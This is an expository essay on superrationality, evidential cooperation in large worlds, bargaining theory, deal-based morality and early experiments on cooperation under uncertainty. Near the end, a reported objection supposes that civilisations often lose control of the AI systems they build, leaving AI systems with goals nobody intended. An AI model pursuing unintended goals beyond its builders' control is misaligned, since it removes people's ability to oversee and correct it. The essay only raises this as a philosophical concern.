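If a choice can matter for what it is evidence of, medical cases like Skyrms's smoker seem to require foolish decisions. Oesterheld discusses Yudkowsky's version, in which a gene makes people likely to chew gum and to die of throat abscesses, while the gum itself gives some protection:

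| | Has the gene | Does not have the gene |
|---|---|---|
| **Chews gum** | 89% die | 8% die |
| **Doesn't chew gum** | 99% die | 11% die |

Suppose that 90% of chewers and 10% of non-chewers have the gene. Then about 81% of chewers die, compared with 20% of non-chewers, even though chewing would make everyone safer. Cooperating because it is good news looks like the same mistake as avoiding gum because chewing is bad news.

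Oesterheld has two replies. The first is that a gene causes both the chewing and the deaths, whereas similar reasoners make matching choices because they carry out similar reasoning, like two calculators given the same sum. Some theories, including timeless decision theory and a version of causal decision theory by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, count only the second kind of link, so they recommend both chewing and cooperating. Evidential decision theory doesn't distinguish between the two kinds, so its supporters need the second reply, which is that people in the study presumably chewed because they felt like it. If you instead decide by reading the study and doing a calculation, that already explains your choice. Your choice is then weak evidence about your genes, just as wet grass is weak evidence of rain if you know the sprinkler was on.

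The second reply creates a problem for ECL. If you made your choice because you had read decision theory and done a calculation, then the choice is evidence mainly about other agents who have done something similar, and they may be a very small share of all agents.

Another worry is that our cooperating might make some agents less likely to cooperate. Oesterheld finds this implausible. Suppose you think 0.1% of agents who have considered ECL cooperate, and then learn that an agent picked at random does. You would raise your estimate slightly, but if that agent were negatively linked to the rest, you would have to lower it.

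There is also a mathematical limit on how negatively correlated many agents' choices can be. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always match. Covariance is positive when two agents tend to choose alike and negative when they tend to differ. If cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0, the average covariance between pairs among n agents can be as high as 1/4 but no lower than −1/(4(n − 1)). For an average agent among a billion, the covariances with all the others could therefore add up to as much as 250 million, but never to less than −1/4. An unusual agent's total could still be lower. But we can't exploit this by becoming contrarians, because agents similar to us would do the same.

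The objection that our choices are linked only to those of close copies is harder to answer. Close copies mostly share our values, so we have little reason to trade with them. Oesterheld replies that agents with very different minds can use the same decision theory. That makes some link with strangers plausible, but ECL also depends on how strong that link is compared with our link to agents who share our values. When those agents cooperate along with us, each of them gives up something we want. If our link with them is ten times as strong as our link with strangers, cooperation benefits us only if help is worth more than ten times what the helper gives up, however many agents there are.

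### Why the effect is weak on Earth

Oesterheld doesn't think superrationality matters much between people on Earth. They know too much about each other, and there are far fewer of them than there may be agents in the universe, so weak links between their decisions add up to less. He considers causal cooperation more important among people, and says that superrationality did not evolve strongly in humans, who have hard-wired alternatives to it.

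Oesterheld also leans towards thinking that people don't have strong acausal intuitions in everyday life. If so, the decisions of those who do reason this way aren't closely correlated with the average person's. Even if he received a letter like Hofstadter's, he wouldn't think his choice nearly settled what the others did, though he would cooperate in some circumstances. Drescher, by contrast, hoped to use acausal reasoning to justify stopping for a stranded motorist. Large elections may be an exception, and decision theorists often mention them as a realistic case where the number of people involved brings out the difference between causal and evidential decision theory.

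### One set of weights

Agents who want to cooperate still have to decide how much to do for whom. This is easy in the donation game, where all the players are in the same position. It is harder in Oesterheld's cake example, where three similar reasoners can send each other cake but can't talk. You like vanilla twice as much as strawberry, the second player likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla, and the third likes both equally. The numbers count each player's less preferred flavour as 1 unit per cake:

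| | Starts with | Value | After an exchange | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **You** | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla | 3 | 1 strawberry, 2 vanilla | 5 |
| **Second player** | 3 vanilla | 3 | 1 strawberry | 4 |
| **Third player** | 1 strawberry | 1 | 2 vanilla | 2 |

Everyone gains, but further gains are possible. If you then gave the third player your strawberry cake for three quarters of a vanilla cake, you would have 5.5 and they would have 2.25. Many other divisions also leave everyone better off than at the start, and the players have to settle on one without talking.

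Oesterheld's solution is for all cooperators to adopt a single set of compromise values. He relies on a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. The theorem assumes that expected utilities can represent both each person's preferences and the compromise. It also assumes that if everyone likes one prospect at least as much as another, the compromise ranks it at least as high. It follows that the compromise must be a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, with a fixed weight for each person.

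The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and you could even put all the weight on yourself. But Oesterheld and Treutlein both argue that everyone should use the same weights. Suppose two agents each count their own values double. Each will refuse to give up 1 unit to give the other 1.5, although both would gain half a unit if both agreed. Treutlein proves that when agents can vary their help smoothly, those who use different weights from each other always miss some gains like these.

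Using the same weights also makes coordination easier. If the agents' values add up across the universe, each agent can do its part locally without knowing what the others are doing. But an agent that wants a theorem proved somewhere, and doesn't care about a second proof, needs to know whether anyone else is working on it.

Choosing the weights is the hard part, because utilities have no natural unit. Doubling all your utilities wouldn't change your choices, but it would double your influence on the sum. You could rescale everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1, but then a millionaire might have to spend half their fortune on a beggar's wishes for little in return, and would do better by not cooperating.

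Another suggestion is to scale everyone's utilities to have the same variance, a measure of spread. In a counterexample from Treutlein, one player can give up 1 unit to provide 3 to another, who has no way of helping in return. Their utilities already have the same variance, so the first player has to help without gaining anything. Treutlein concludes that a compromise must leave everyone expecting to gain.

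How much agents expect to gain depends on what they know when they choose the weights. Suppose two agents will each receive buttons for a distant machine that makes only one kind of cake, equally likely to be strawberry or vanilla. One likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other the reverse. Each can give themselves one cake or the other agent 1.2 cakes. If they agree beforehand that whoever prefers the flavour gets all the cake, each can expect 2.2 units of value, compared with 1.5 if both serve themselves. Once they learn that the machine makes vanilla, the strawberry lover would rather back out. Oesterheld therefore wants cooperators to settle the weights before they learn whom the deal will favour.

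### The Nash bargaining solution

Treutlein prefers to pick the outcome first, using bargaining theory, and then work out the weights from it. The main candidate is a rule that John Nash proposed in 1950. Under this rule, the chosen outcome maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point, which is what each side would get without a deal.

In Treutlein's example, Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5. Each unit either of them spends on Alice's goals is worth 1 to her. Bob's goals have diminishing returns, so x units from one person are worth √(2x) to him. If each spends everything on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16. Under Nash's rule, each spends about 1.85 on Bob's goals and the rest on Alice's, so Alice gets 11.3 and Bob gets 3.85. Bob gains because small amounts from two people are worth more to him than a large amount from one.

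Agents in ECL don't bargain with each other, so they have to arrive at the same rule separately. Treutlein suggests that Nash's rule could be a Schelling point, a choice that stands out enough for people to settle on it without communicating. The rule follows from a few plausible conditions, such as that the outcome shouldn't depend on the units in which we measure utility and that nobody should be able to gain unless someone else loses. Models in which two impatient parties take turns making offers lead to nearly the same outcome. Treutlein also observes that far more academic papers discuss Nash's rule than its closest rival, but admits that this may be because Nash is famous and proposed his rule first. Aliens might still think of the same simple rule without having heard of Nash.

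Treutlein uses Spohn's idea of a dependency equilibrium to address whether it would be rational to keep to such a deal. In a dependency equilibrium, the players share beliefs about how their moves are connected, and each chosen move is best given what making it implies about the others' moves. A Nash equilibrium instead holds the others' moves fixed. Suppose two players in the standard dilemma think there is a 99% chance that both will cooperate and a 1% chance that both will defect. A player who cooperates can expect 3 points, and one who defects can expect 1. As the 1% shrinks towards zero, these beliefs approach certainty that both will cooperate, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium.

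Treutlein proves that the Nash bargaining solution is one too, but so is any plan that gives everyone at least what they would get in a Nash equilibrium. Very uneven deals therefore also qualify, which is the same problem that Tennenholtz's folk theorem for programs has. The proof also relies on everyone believing that if they depart from the plan, the others will abandon it, and it doesn't show why anyone would have reason to believe this.

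### How doubt shrinks the gains

Treutlein also calculates what happens when agents doubt that suitable partners exist. Suppose there are two kinds of agent, each with 1 unit of resources, and that spending x units on a goal produces √x units of value. Let q be the number of agents of the other kind you expect for each agent of your own kind. If there is only one possible partner, q is the probability that it exists. Agents of the other kind have the same belief about your kind.

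An agent that spends everything on its own goal gets 1. If each agent gives away a share s of its resources, each can expect √(1 − s) + q√s. This is highest when s = q²/(1 + q²), where it equals √(1 + q²). By symmetry, this split is also the Nash bargaining solution.

The gains are larger if value grows with the logarithm of resources, so that each doubling adds the same amount. The last column assumes this, and that each agent has a billion units of resources:

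| Belief in the partner (q) | Share given away, square-root case | Gain, square-root case | Gain, logarithmic case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 12% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.5% | 8% |

In the square-root case, cutting the belief to a tenth cuts the gain to about an eightieth. The researcher Stuart Armstrong had called this a "double decrease", because the partner is less likely to exist and, since it also doubts that you exist, it gives you less. In the logarithmic case, the first small share of help is worth so much that doubt reduces the gain less. The argument for ECL therefore depends on how quickly additional resources lose their value, as well as on how many agents there are.

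These results assume that all agents start from the same beliefs about which kinds exist. Treutlein warns that dropping this assumption could reduce the gains further or undermine the analysis completely.

### Coalitions, threats and races to commit

Some agents might do better in a deal with fewer participants. In one of Treutlein's examples, three agents would each get 3 alone. Two of them can help each other a lot, but the third can do little for either. If all three make a deal under Nash's rule, the two helpful agents get 4.33 each and the third gets 5.67. If the two leave the third out, they get 5 each.

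This conflicts with Oesterheld's claim that we should help those who can't help us. He would reply that if we exclude partners who contribute little, more capable agents will exclude us. That is a good reason for agents who don't know how capable they are compared with others. But the two helpful agents here know that nobody else could help them, so it gives them no reason to include the third.

Sometimes no deal is stable. In another example, three agents would get 5, 5 and 15 without cooperating. The first two can get 8 each by working together, but this leaves the third with only 5. No possible outcome gives the first two at least 8 each and the third at least 15, so someone always has a reason to reject the deal. Treutlein proposes changing the disagreement point, so that each agent's fallback is what it could get when the others form the coalition that is worst for it. A stable deal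 then always exists, provided that values add up across the universe, but in this example the third agent has to accept less than 15.

Threats can also shift the disagreement point. Suppose two agents would get 3 each without a deal and 4 each with one, and one of them can take 6 from the other by giving up 1 of its own. If the bargaining starts from this threat, Nash's rule gives the threatener 4.75 and the victim 2.5, which is less than the 3 the victim would have had with no deal and no threat. Treutlein shows that this outcome is also a dependency equilibrium, so evidential reasoning alone doesn't rule it out.

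Treutlein thinks threats should matter even less in ECL than in ordinary bargaining. People often can't bind themselves to carry out a costly threat, and rational agents should arguably refuse to give in to coercion. A distant civilisation also can't announce a threat to us, though it might expect us to work out what it could do. How to define a fair starting point for bargaining remains an open problem.

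A related danger is that agents will race to commit first. Suppose two agents who can predict each other have 10 units to divide. If one binds itself to accept no less than 8, and the other foresees this before committing to anything, the second can do no better than accept 2. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit early, perhaps before thinking carefully about the other. If both commit to accepting no less than 8, neither gets anything.

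Treutlein mentions this problem briefly, citing a 2019 discussion by Daniel Kokotajlo. You can't just work out what other agents will do and then choose your best response, because what they do may depend on how you have committed to respond. In a comment on a draft, the researcher Max Daniel connected this to his doubts about whether ECL has practical implications for humans.

Agents who think alike have a reason not to rush to demand 8, since the others would do the same. This doesn't protect them from an agent that reasons differently. They could adopt a policy of rejecting unfair offers, so that nobody gains by predicting that they will accept 2. But then both sides need the same idea of fairness, which the bargaining rule was supposed to provide.

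These problems have had limited attention. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of work on ECL lists work up to 2025, including papers on whether our choices are analogous to those of AI systems and whether we can benefit the values of distant AIs. The centre says ECL is not currently one of its research priorities.

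## 2017 to 2023: whether such deals can be a moral system

Oesterheld and Treutlein ask what agents with given values can gain by cooperating. In 2017 the blogger McCluskey, who had reviewed Drescher's book, asked whether such deals, along with more ordinary ones, could make up morality. His essay takes its name from Hanson and much of its reasoning from Drescher. Hanson had denied that dealism was a claim about what is morally right, so the moral system is McCluskey's own, though McCluskey expected Hanson's views to be similar.

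### Morality as a set of agreements

McCluskey sees morality as rules that agents agree on, especially rules that everyone could adopt. He uses "agreement" broadly enough to count a cat letting you stroke it in exchange for affection as a deal. He considers superrational cooperation a fairly typical example of a morally important deal, and includes acausal trade without arguing for it. He sees no deep difference between moral rules and other useful rules, though calling a rule moral may make people take it more seriously.

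McCluskey thinks most moral systems can explain why morality is good for the world or why you should follow it, but not both. Utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most welfare, counting everyone equally, explains the first well. But most people reject it, apparently because they want to treat themselves and their friends as more valuable than distant strangers. Dealism is supposed to explain both. A broad agreement won't be popular unless it is mostly good, and almost everyone has something to gain from joining, except people like despots, who can get what they want without agreeing to anything.

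Suppose each of 100 people can follow a rule that costs them $10 a year and saves each of the others $1. If they all follow it, each gains a net $89, so they would all vote for it. But once the rule is in force, anyone who secretly breaks it saves $10 and loses nothing. The rule's benefit to the group therefore doesn't give a member a reason to obey it when nobody is watching.

McCluskey fills this gap with Drescher's argument. He thinks people underestimate their ability to make agreements of the form "I'll behave when nobody's looking if you will too", which they would do by changing how they make decisions at a level close to their basic goals. On the evidential calculation, following the rule in secret is worthwhile if it raises each of the other 99 people's chance of following it by more than about ten percentage points. That is a strong correlation to expect between neighbours, and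 a causal decision theorist would ignore it anyway. So dealism's answer to "why should I?" is good where others can see and punish a breach, but disputed where they can't.

The claim that broad deals are good for the world can also fail, because a deal only has to be good for the people who make it. The same 100 people could agree to dump their waste in a river, which would harm a village downstream. McCluskey expects rules to become more universal over time, but the 100 people have little reason to include the village if it has little to offer them.

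### Why better monitoring should matter

If morality consists of useful deals, it is surprising that so many moral rules are rigid. McCluskey borrows an explanation from the researchers Peter DeScioli and Robert Kurzban, who argue that people developed moral rules largely to decide which side to take in a dispute. People want to know which side others will take, so they prefer rules that depend on facts everyone can see. Suppose someone can stop a runaway trolley from killing five people only by killing one. Observers can easily tell whether this person killed anyone, but not whether there was another way to save the five. "Don't kill" is therefore easier to agree on than "do whatever saves the most lives".

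McCluskey sees the same pattern in vegetarianism. Other people can easily check whether someone eats meat. But a vegetarian who eats eggs may be supporting farms that keep hens in cruel conditions and kill them when they stop laying, while some animals raised for meat live fairly happily. He thinks the rule against eating meat is popular mainly because it obscures who is responsible for the hens' deaths.

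McCluskey therefore expects rules to become more utilitarian as technology makes it easier to see what people do, because people can then agree on subtler rules. Suppose you give up 1 unit of benefit by following a rule, and others take 3 from you if they catch you breaking it. You then have a reason to follow the rule if the chance of being caught is above one third. Neighbours might catch 80% of those who break a blunt rule but only 20% of those who break a rule against doing more harm than good, so only the blunt rule would work. If better records raised the second figure to 50%, the subtler rule would work too.

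McCluskey gives several examples, which he admits don't show the pattern as clearly as he would like. One is that the internet has created social pressure to share source code and research data. He also cites *The Institutional Revolution*, which argues that better measurement helped society agree to stop duelling. But better monitoring makes every rule easier to enforce, including rules that benefit only those who monitor. The forecast is more plausible where the people who must follow the rules also help choose them.

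In 2018 McCluskey added that Harsanyi's theorem gives a clearer reason to expect moral systems to become more utilitarian. But the theorem does not specify how much weight each person's utility gets, so it also allows a compromise that almost ignores some people.

### Contractarianism and eigenmorality

McCluskey calls contractarianism the mainstream view most similar to dealism. He says dealism covers a broader set of agents and depends less on the initial conditions, though he had not found time to read Gauthier. The claim about initial conditions is doubtful, because Gauthier ruled out starting positions in which people keep what they gained by coercing others or making them worse off, and dealism has no such limit. Under dealism, if I can seize half your harvest, I won't accept a deal that leaves me with less than that, so the terms depend more on who was strong to begin with.

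McCluskey also mentions a proposal from *Eigenmorality*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, which starts from the idea that a moral person cooperates with moral people and refuses to cooperate with immoral ones. This looks circular, because you have to know who is moral before you can apply it. Google's original method for ranking web pages had the same problem, since it treated a page as important if other important pages linked to it. You can solve both problems by starting with equal scores and updating them repeatedly until they settle.

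Suppose Ann is nice to everyone, Ben is nice to Ann but not to Cal, and Cal is nice to neither of the others. Everyone starts with a score of 1 and counts as being nice to themselves. In each round, your new score is the sum of everyone's current scores, each multiplied by how nice you are to that person. Aaronson and his student Tyler Singer-Clark compared two ways of measuring niceness. In "eigenjesus", being nice counts as 1 and not being nice as 0. In "eigenmoses", not being nice counts as −1, so you raise your score by refusing to be nice to someone whose score is negative.

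| | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Eigenjesus, round 1** | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Round 2** | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| **Round 3** | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| **Long-run proportions** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Eigenmoses, round 1** | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| **Round 2** | 3 | 5 | −5 |
| **Round 3** | 3 | 13 | −13 |
| **Long-run proportions** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Eigenjesus ranks Ann and Ben equally in the long run. Under eigenmoses, what Ann loses by being nice to Cal cancels the credit she earns by being nice to Ben. The "eigen" in both names comes from "eigenvector", the mathematical term for a set of stable proportions like these.

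Singer-Clark calculated eigenjesus and eigenmoses scores for programs in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Under eigenjesus, the program that always cooperates came first and tit for tat finished in the middle. Under eigenmoses, a program that retaliates only after two defections came first, tit for tat came sixth, and the program that always cooperates scored below the median. The program that always defects came last on both measures. The scores didn't account for which program had started a run of mutual defection, and the programs had no information about how their partners treated others.

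Aaronson also describes a case where both measures go badly wrong. In a society of 100 people, 98 are nice to each other and cruel to the other two, whom they recognise by some trivial feature. The two are nice to each other and mean to the rest. Both measures rate the majority as almost perfectly good and the minority as almost perfectly bad. Under eigenmoses, each member of the majority has 98 − 2 = 96 credits after the first round, and each member of the minority has −96. With a split of 51 to 49, the scores would start at 2 and −2 but end in the same proportions, so the larger group always counts as the good one.

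Dealism faces the same danger, since 98 people can make a deal at the expense of two. Aaronson doesn't offer eigenmorality as the ultimate basis of morality, because choosing between measures like eigenjesus and eigenmoses is itself a moral judgement. He thinks eigenmorality could still be useful, just as Google's rankings are useful even though their designers needed some prior idea of which pages were important.

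### Helping others for your own sake

Someone who helps strangers because similar people will then help them is still looking after their own interests. Oesterheld distinguishes this from altruism in the usual sense, which means having other people's welfare among your goals. Superrationality only gives you a reason to behave like an altruist. Oesterheld calls himself an altruist in the usual sense and thinks most people are too.

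He illustrates the difference with two imaginary philosophers from Yudkowsky. One recommends selfishness because everyone is better off when people take the best-paid jobs and don't meddle with society. The other recommends kindness but appeals only to your own good, arguing that kind people are happier and do better in life.

Oesterheld therefore rejects Drescher's claim to derive an "ought" from an "is". He thinks the argument starts with an "ought" that the agent already accepts, such as egoism, and draws unexpected conclusions from it about what to do. He compares the agent to an egoist in sixteenth-century Spain, where people who aren't aligned with Catholicism face punishment. She best serves her own interests by acting as though her goals were purely Catholic. In a sense she has derived a new morality from selfishness, but Oesterheld doubts that philosophers who study the foundations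 of ethics would find this very exciting.

Drescher could accept most of this, since he says in the *Transcript* of his 2009 talk that the choice to cooperate is "still ultimately grounded in your own goals". But the Spanish example raises a further problem, because what the egoist ought to do depends on what the authorities reward. If they reward her for denouncing her neighbours, she should denounce them. A deal among equals is better because each side can refuse, but a side that is less able to refuse is in a position more like the egoist's.

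One reply is that morality can come from deals even if moral people aren't thinking about deals. *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* considers cases like Parfit's driver in the desert, who rescues only people who will pay afterwards. Such cases favour minds that can keep their side of a bargain when doing so can no longer benefit them. The post suggests that our evolutionary history included many such cases, and that the actions they favoured now feel like things we should do. Oesterheld similarly says that human altruism evolved because it spread people's genes, but is no less genuine for that.

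A reader of McCluskey's essay added that people prefer partners who don't calculate. If you admit that you are good because it benefits you, others will trust you less, so people have a reason to deny that dealism describes their morality. This may explain why a morality based on deals wouldn't feel like a deal. It doesn't give a reason to act morally to someone who lacks the feeling of duty, or who has it but now regards it as a device for keeping bargains.

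### Kantian players

Some economists have built a moral motive directly into game theory. In standard game theory, players ask what would happen if they alone changed their move, whereas a Kantian player asks what would happen if everyone did. *Universalizing and The We* describes two existing models of this kind and proposes a third.

In John Roemer's model, players choose only among outcomes in which everyone acts the same way. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, they cooperate because each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Roemer proved that in a large class of games, such players reach a Pareto-efficient outcome, meaning that no player could do better without another doing worse.

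Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull instead give each player a degree of morality, k, between 0 and 1. The player gives weight k to what they would get if the other player made the same move, and weight 1 − k to what they expect to get. With the standard points, this player cooperates with someone who is sure to defect if k is above 1/3, and with someone who is sure to cooperate if k is above 1/2.

These thresholds are the same as those for a superrational player whose partner shares their reasoning with probability s and otherwise always defects or always cooperates. But k measures what a player cares about, whereas s measures what a player believes. Unlike a superrational egoist, a Kantian can therefore cooperate while being sure that the other player's decision is independent of their own.

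Alger and Weibull argue that evolution selects a degree of morality equal to how strongly people tend to meet others of their own type. *Universalizing and The We* objects that people in the earlier models can't choose how moral to be, although this choice is central to moral agency. Its model adds the option to "universalise" a move, which gives a player the payoff they would have had if the other player had made the same move. Any difference from the player's actual payoff is psychological. Someone who universalises and cooperates feels as though they have 3 points even if the other player defects, which the paper compares to forgiveness. Someone who universalises and defects against a cooperator feels as though they have only 1 point, which the paper compares to guilt.

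A player who universalises does best by cooperating, for a sure 3 points, while one who doesn't does best by defecting, for 5 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. If the other player cooperates with probability p, universalising and not universalising are equally good when 3 = 1 + 4p, so p is 1/2. In this equilibrium each player cooperates half the time and averages 2.25 actual points, compared with 1 when both always defect. In two other equilibria, one player always cooperates and the other always defects. The paper sets these aside because a moral rule should require the same of everyone.

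These models show how far moral motives could support cooperation, but not why an egoist should acquire such motives. They avoid the dilemma by changing the payoffs the players care about, as does MacIntosh's proposal to change what you want.

### Animals, infants and future people

Another question for a morality based on deals is how to treat those with nothing to offer. McCluskey says dealism gives us only weak incentives to widen the circle of agents who count, because we interact constantly with members of our own group but very little with animals or with people who will live millions of years from now.

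He thinks this fits how people behave. Many are upset by cruelty to cats, and far fewer by cruelty to pigs, because we have cooperative relationships with cats but mostly eat pigs. That may well explain people's attitudes, but it would be a poor justification for them, since having no arrangement with us doesn't make a pig suffer less. One reader objected that dealism seems to permit torturing animals for fun, since they can't strike back.

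Oesterheld thinks superrationality leaves out many humans too, because it gives us a reason to help only other superrational agents. He imagines Alice, a causal decision theorist who would defect even against her own copy. Our cooperating with her is no evidence that she will cooperate, but few people would conclude that her suffering doesn't matter. Many philosophers are causal decision theorists like Alice, and young children and most or all animals don't reason superrationally either. Oesterheld cares about all of them for their own sake and concludes that superrationality and ordinary morality differ greatly on whose interests count.

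Drescher includes more beings than this. According to a reader's summary of *Good and Real*, he excludes only beings that don't make choices, in the sense of comparing alternatives and picking one for the sake of a goal. Alice makes choices, so she is protected. The argument depends on how your decision relates to the decisions of those who could harm you, so the being you help doesn't have to return the favour or know any decision theory. If you thought it best to kill weaker beings whenever that suited you, stronger beings in a similar position would think it best to kill you.

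Drescher's line is still hard to defend in borderline cases. On this definition, a pig qualifies more clearly than a newborn baby. A second reader, replying to the summary, asked whether we could torture a fish for some small benefit if it had no moral status. This reader thought not, and saw no obvious moral weight in the symmetry that Drescher relies on. The argument also requires stronger beings to draw a line that includes us. If we exclude beings that don't choose, stronger beings might exclude those that can't prove theorems in their heads. Drescher could answer that choosing is a relevant difference and proving theorems isn't, but the stronger beings would have to agree.

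Infants and future people are easier to include than animals. Every adult was once an infant who depended on others, so caring for infants is like stopping for a stranded motorist after a stranger has stopped for you. Future generations are in the position of the next player in Oesterheld's donation ladder. Our descendants can't repay us, but our ancestors faced the same choice. In both cases we already know what others did for us, so the argument relies on Drescher's controversial view that we should act as if their help still depended on our choice. Even with that view, the argument doesn't cover an infant who will never grow up to make such choices.

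Philosophers who base morality on a contract have long faced this problem. Peter Carruthers accepts the consequence for animals, arguing in *The Animals Issue* that they have no moral standing. Christine Korsgaard starts from Kant, who also connected morality with rational agents making laws together, but concludes that animals do have moral standing. In *Fellow Creatures*, she argues that we claim to matter in two ways. As autonomous beings, we claim the standing to make laws for ourselves and each other, which commits us to making moral laws with other autonomous beings. We also treat our own good as worth pursuing simply because things can be good or bad for us. The same is true of every sentient animal, so consistency commits us to treating its good as important too.

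Korsgaard (2022), in *Precis of fellow creatures*, agrees that animals have moral standing but rejects the "marginal cases" argument, a common objection to views like Kant's. According to this argument, rationality can't confer moral standing because we give standing to infants and others who aren't rational. On Korsgaard's view, standing belongs to the subject of a whole life rather than to someone at one stage of it, so an infant has the same standing as the adult it will become.

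Deals can account for the first of Korsgaard's two claims, about making laws with others, but not for the second. A dealist could still protect pigs if enough people cared about them, since those people would ask for that protection as part of a deal. Alternatively, we could treat deals as only part of morality. Cooperation would then govern how we treat agents with abilities like ours, and direct concern for welfare would cover those who can't bargain. This view is closer to what most people believe, but accepting it means giving up the claim that morality consists of agreements.

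### Slavery and choosing before you know your place

Some people have been left out of deals because others had power over them. McCluskey asks whether dealism endorses slavery under some conditions and answers, "Sort of." He reasons that if slaves in 1800 had too little influence to bargain for their freedom, dealism offered no workable way to abolish slavery then. He says the same is true of any moral system without a convincing argument for being moral. To persuade him that another system is better, someone would have to show that people in 1800 didn't know about it and would have used it to abolish slavery if they had.

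This reply treats a moral system as a tool for changing behaviour. But people also want to use a moral system to judge whether slavery was wrong. An argument against slavery can be correct even if no slaveholder listens to it, just as a proof can be correct even if nobody reads it. By McCluskey's test, a system that permitted slavery in 1800 would be no worse than one that prohibited it without changing anyone's behaviour.

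McCluskey added that slavery could end while it was still profitable. Many northerners with no direct interest in slavery helped undermine the laws on runaway slaves, which suggests they valued a more universal ethic. He suspected that technology mattered more than new moral arguments, for example because railways made escape easier. A reader replied that the "Underground Railroad" was mostly not a railway, and that real railways were easy to police. England had clarified its ban on slavery in about 1770, and Parliament ended the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in the empire in 1833, all before railways could have made much difference. McCluskey conceded that he lacked good evidence about why runaways became so important and didn't understand why England had acted.

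A stronger reply to the problem of power is to judge deals from behind what the philosopher John Rawls called a veil of ignorance, where people choose rules before knowing their own place in society. Suppose that in a society of ten, slavery gives each of nine free people 1 unit a year, while the one slave loses 50. The free people gain from keeping slavery if they know they will be free. But behind the veil, each person is equally likely to be any of the ten and would expect to lose 4.1 units a year, so all ten would agree to ban it.

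An updateless agent might follow that agreement even after learning that they are free, just as an updateless player in Oesterheld's donation game cooperates even after learning the others' choices. But a slaveholder may not be updateless, and one who became updateless only after learning that he was free would have no reason to consider the case where he was a slave. He would have to reason from a point before he knew this, and it isn't clear how far back an agent should go or what it would mean to make commitments before having any values. If the agent goes back far enough to imagine that it might have been a pig, the agreement would protect pigs too. But a pig never runs the agent's decision procedure, so this goes well beyond counterfactual mugging, where the agent makes the decision whichever way the coin lands.

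Drescher gives the slaveholder a more selfish reason to give up slavery. If he keeps slaves, people with power over him who reason as he does will enslave him. With the figures above, giving up slavery is in his interest if it lowers his own chance of being enslaved by more than two percentage points. In 1800 a rich planter could easily have thought his chance of being enslaved was smaller than that, so the argument is weakest for the people with the most power to abuse.

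### Whether the deals add up to one code

Agents willing to cooperate could still settle on many different rules, as Tennenholtz's folk theorem shows for programs. McCluskey leaves "deal" and "universalised" somewhat vague and thinks this doesn't affect the main disagreements between moral systems. But the vagueness matters a lot to anyone trying to work out what to do.

In his 2023 essay on acausal normalcy, Critch suggests how distant civilisations might settle on the same moral code. He thinks one-to-one trades, such as paperclips for happy animals, are an inefficient way to cooperate, and that a civilisation does better by working out what the others value as a group and producing it, so that many of them reward it at once. It can also help decide which rules the group adopts, and refuse some kinds of trade in protest. Critch expects this to produce norms that are much less strange than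 the trades. Norms that many civilisations would think of are easier to agree on without communicating, and being common makes them easier still to agree on.

Critch thinks moral philosophers have long been doing roughly this when they reason about which rules would still look good to others considering the same question. His main candidate for a widely shared norm is respect for boundaries, which means getting consent from whoever is on the other side before crossing. His examples of boundaries include cell membranes, skin, fences and national borders. "Ask before entering my home" seems more important to most people than "follow this season's fashions", and Critch thinks this is because the first rule concerns a boundary. Under the same norm, aliens should get our consent before visiting Earth. He doesn't argue at length for the special status of boundaries, and he leaves the full list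 of norms open.

Wei Dai asked why civilisations would adopt a set of norms at all, when each could work out what it ultimately values and merge its utility function with everyone else's. Critch replied that merging is risky and needs rules of its own. For example, a civilisation could exaggerate its preferences before the merger to get a larger share. The parties also have to choose how to combine their values. Suppose one plan gives two civilisations utilities of 10 and 1, and another gives them 5 each. The first plan has the higher sum (11 against 10), but the second has the higher product (25 against 10), which is the measure Nash's bargaining rule uses. Critch concluded that questions about boundaries come before questions about combined utility.

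That is a good answer to the suggestion that merging avoids the problem, but it doesn't show that everyone would agree on where the boundaries are. A slaveholder could have said that abolitionists were violating the boundaries of his property. Respecting a farmer's fence as a boundary also doesn't settle whether the pigs inside had any say in being there.

Dai also doubted that the other members of this society would be much like us. If civilisations often lose control of the AI systems they build, many of the agents we would make agreements with would be AI systems with goals nobody intended. Another reader expected the most aggressive expanders to control the most resources and so have the most influence over the norms. Both worries raise the problem of power again on a larger scale, because a norm that reflects what the strongest parties want may not protect the weak.

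A third critic accepted that such norms might exist but thought they had little relevance to humanity now, when it is building AI systems it doesn't understand. Critch agreed, and had already written that people often treat each other badly despite these norms and that he did not expect AI systems to discover and obey them automatically. He hoped only that thinking about the norms might make people somewhat kinder.

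## 1992 to 2026: experiments on people and on language models

Critch hoped that thinking about acausal norms might make people kinder, which assumes that such arguments can influence people. When Hofstadter wrote to twenty friends, he didn't tell them that they thought alike, so his letter was a poor test of this assumption. Later experimenters varied what players knew about each other, first with people and then with language models, which can play against exact copies of themselves.

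### When people don't know the other's move

The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky ran the best-known experiment, which they reported in *Thinking Through Uncertainty* (1992). Students played a series of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas against unseen opponents. In some games they learned the other player's move before choosing, and in others they did not.

| What the player knew | Defected | Cooperated |
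|---|---|---|
| **The other had defected** | 97% | 3% |
| **The other had cooperated** | 84% | 16% |
| **Nothing** | 63% | 37% |

The 63% defection rate in the last row is surprisingly low. If the students had simply guessed whether the other player had cooperated or defected and acted on the guess, between 84% and 97% of them would have defected. Some students who would have defected on learning either move must therefore have cooperated when they didn't know the move.

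Evidential reasoning explains this better than ordinary kindness does. Someone who wants to be fair has the best reason to cooperate when they know the other player has cooperated, yet only 16% did so. Your own choice can be evidence about the other player's move while that move is unknown, but not once you know it. The players in Oesterheld's example all defected for the same reason after the postal worker told them what the others would do.

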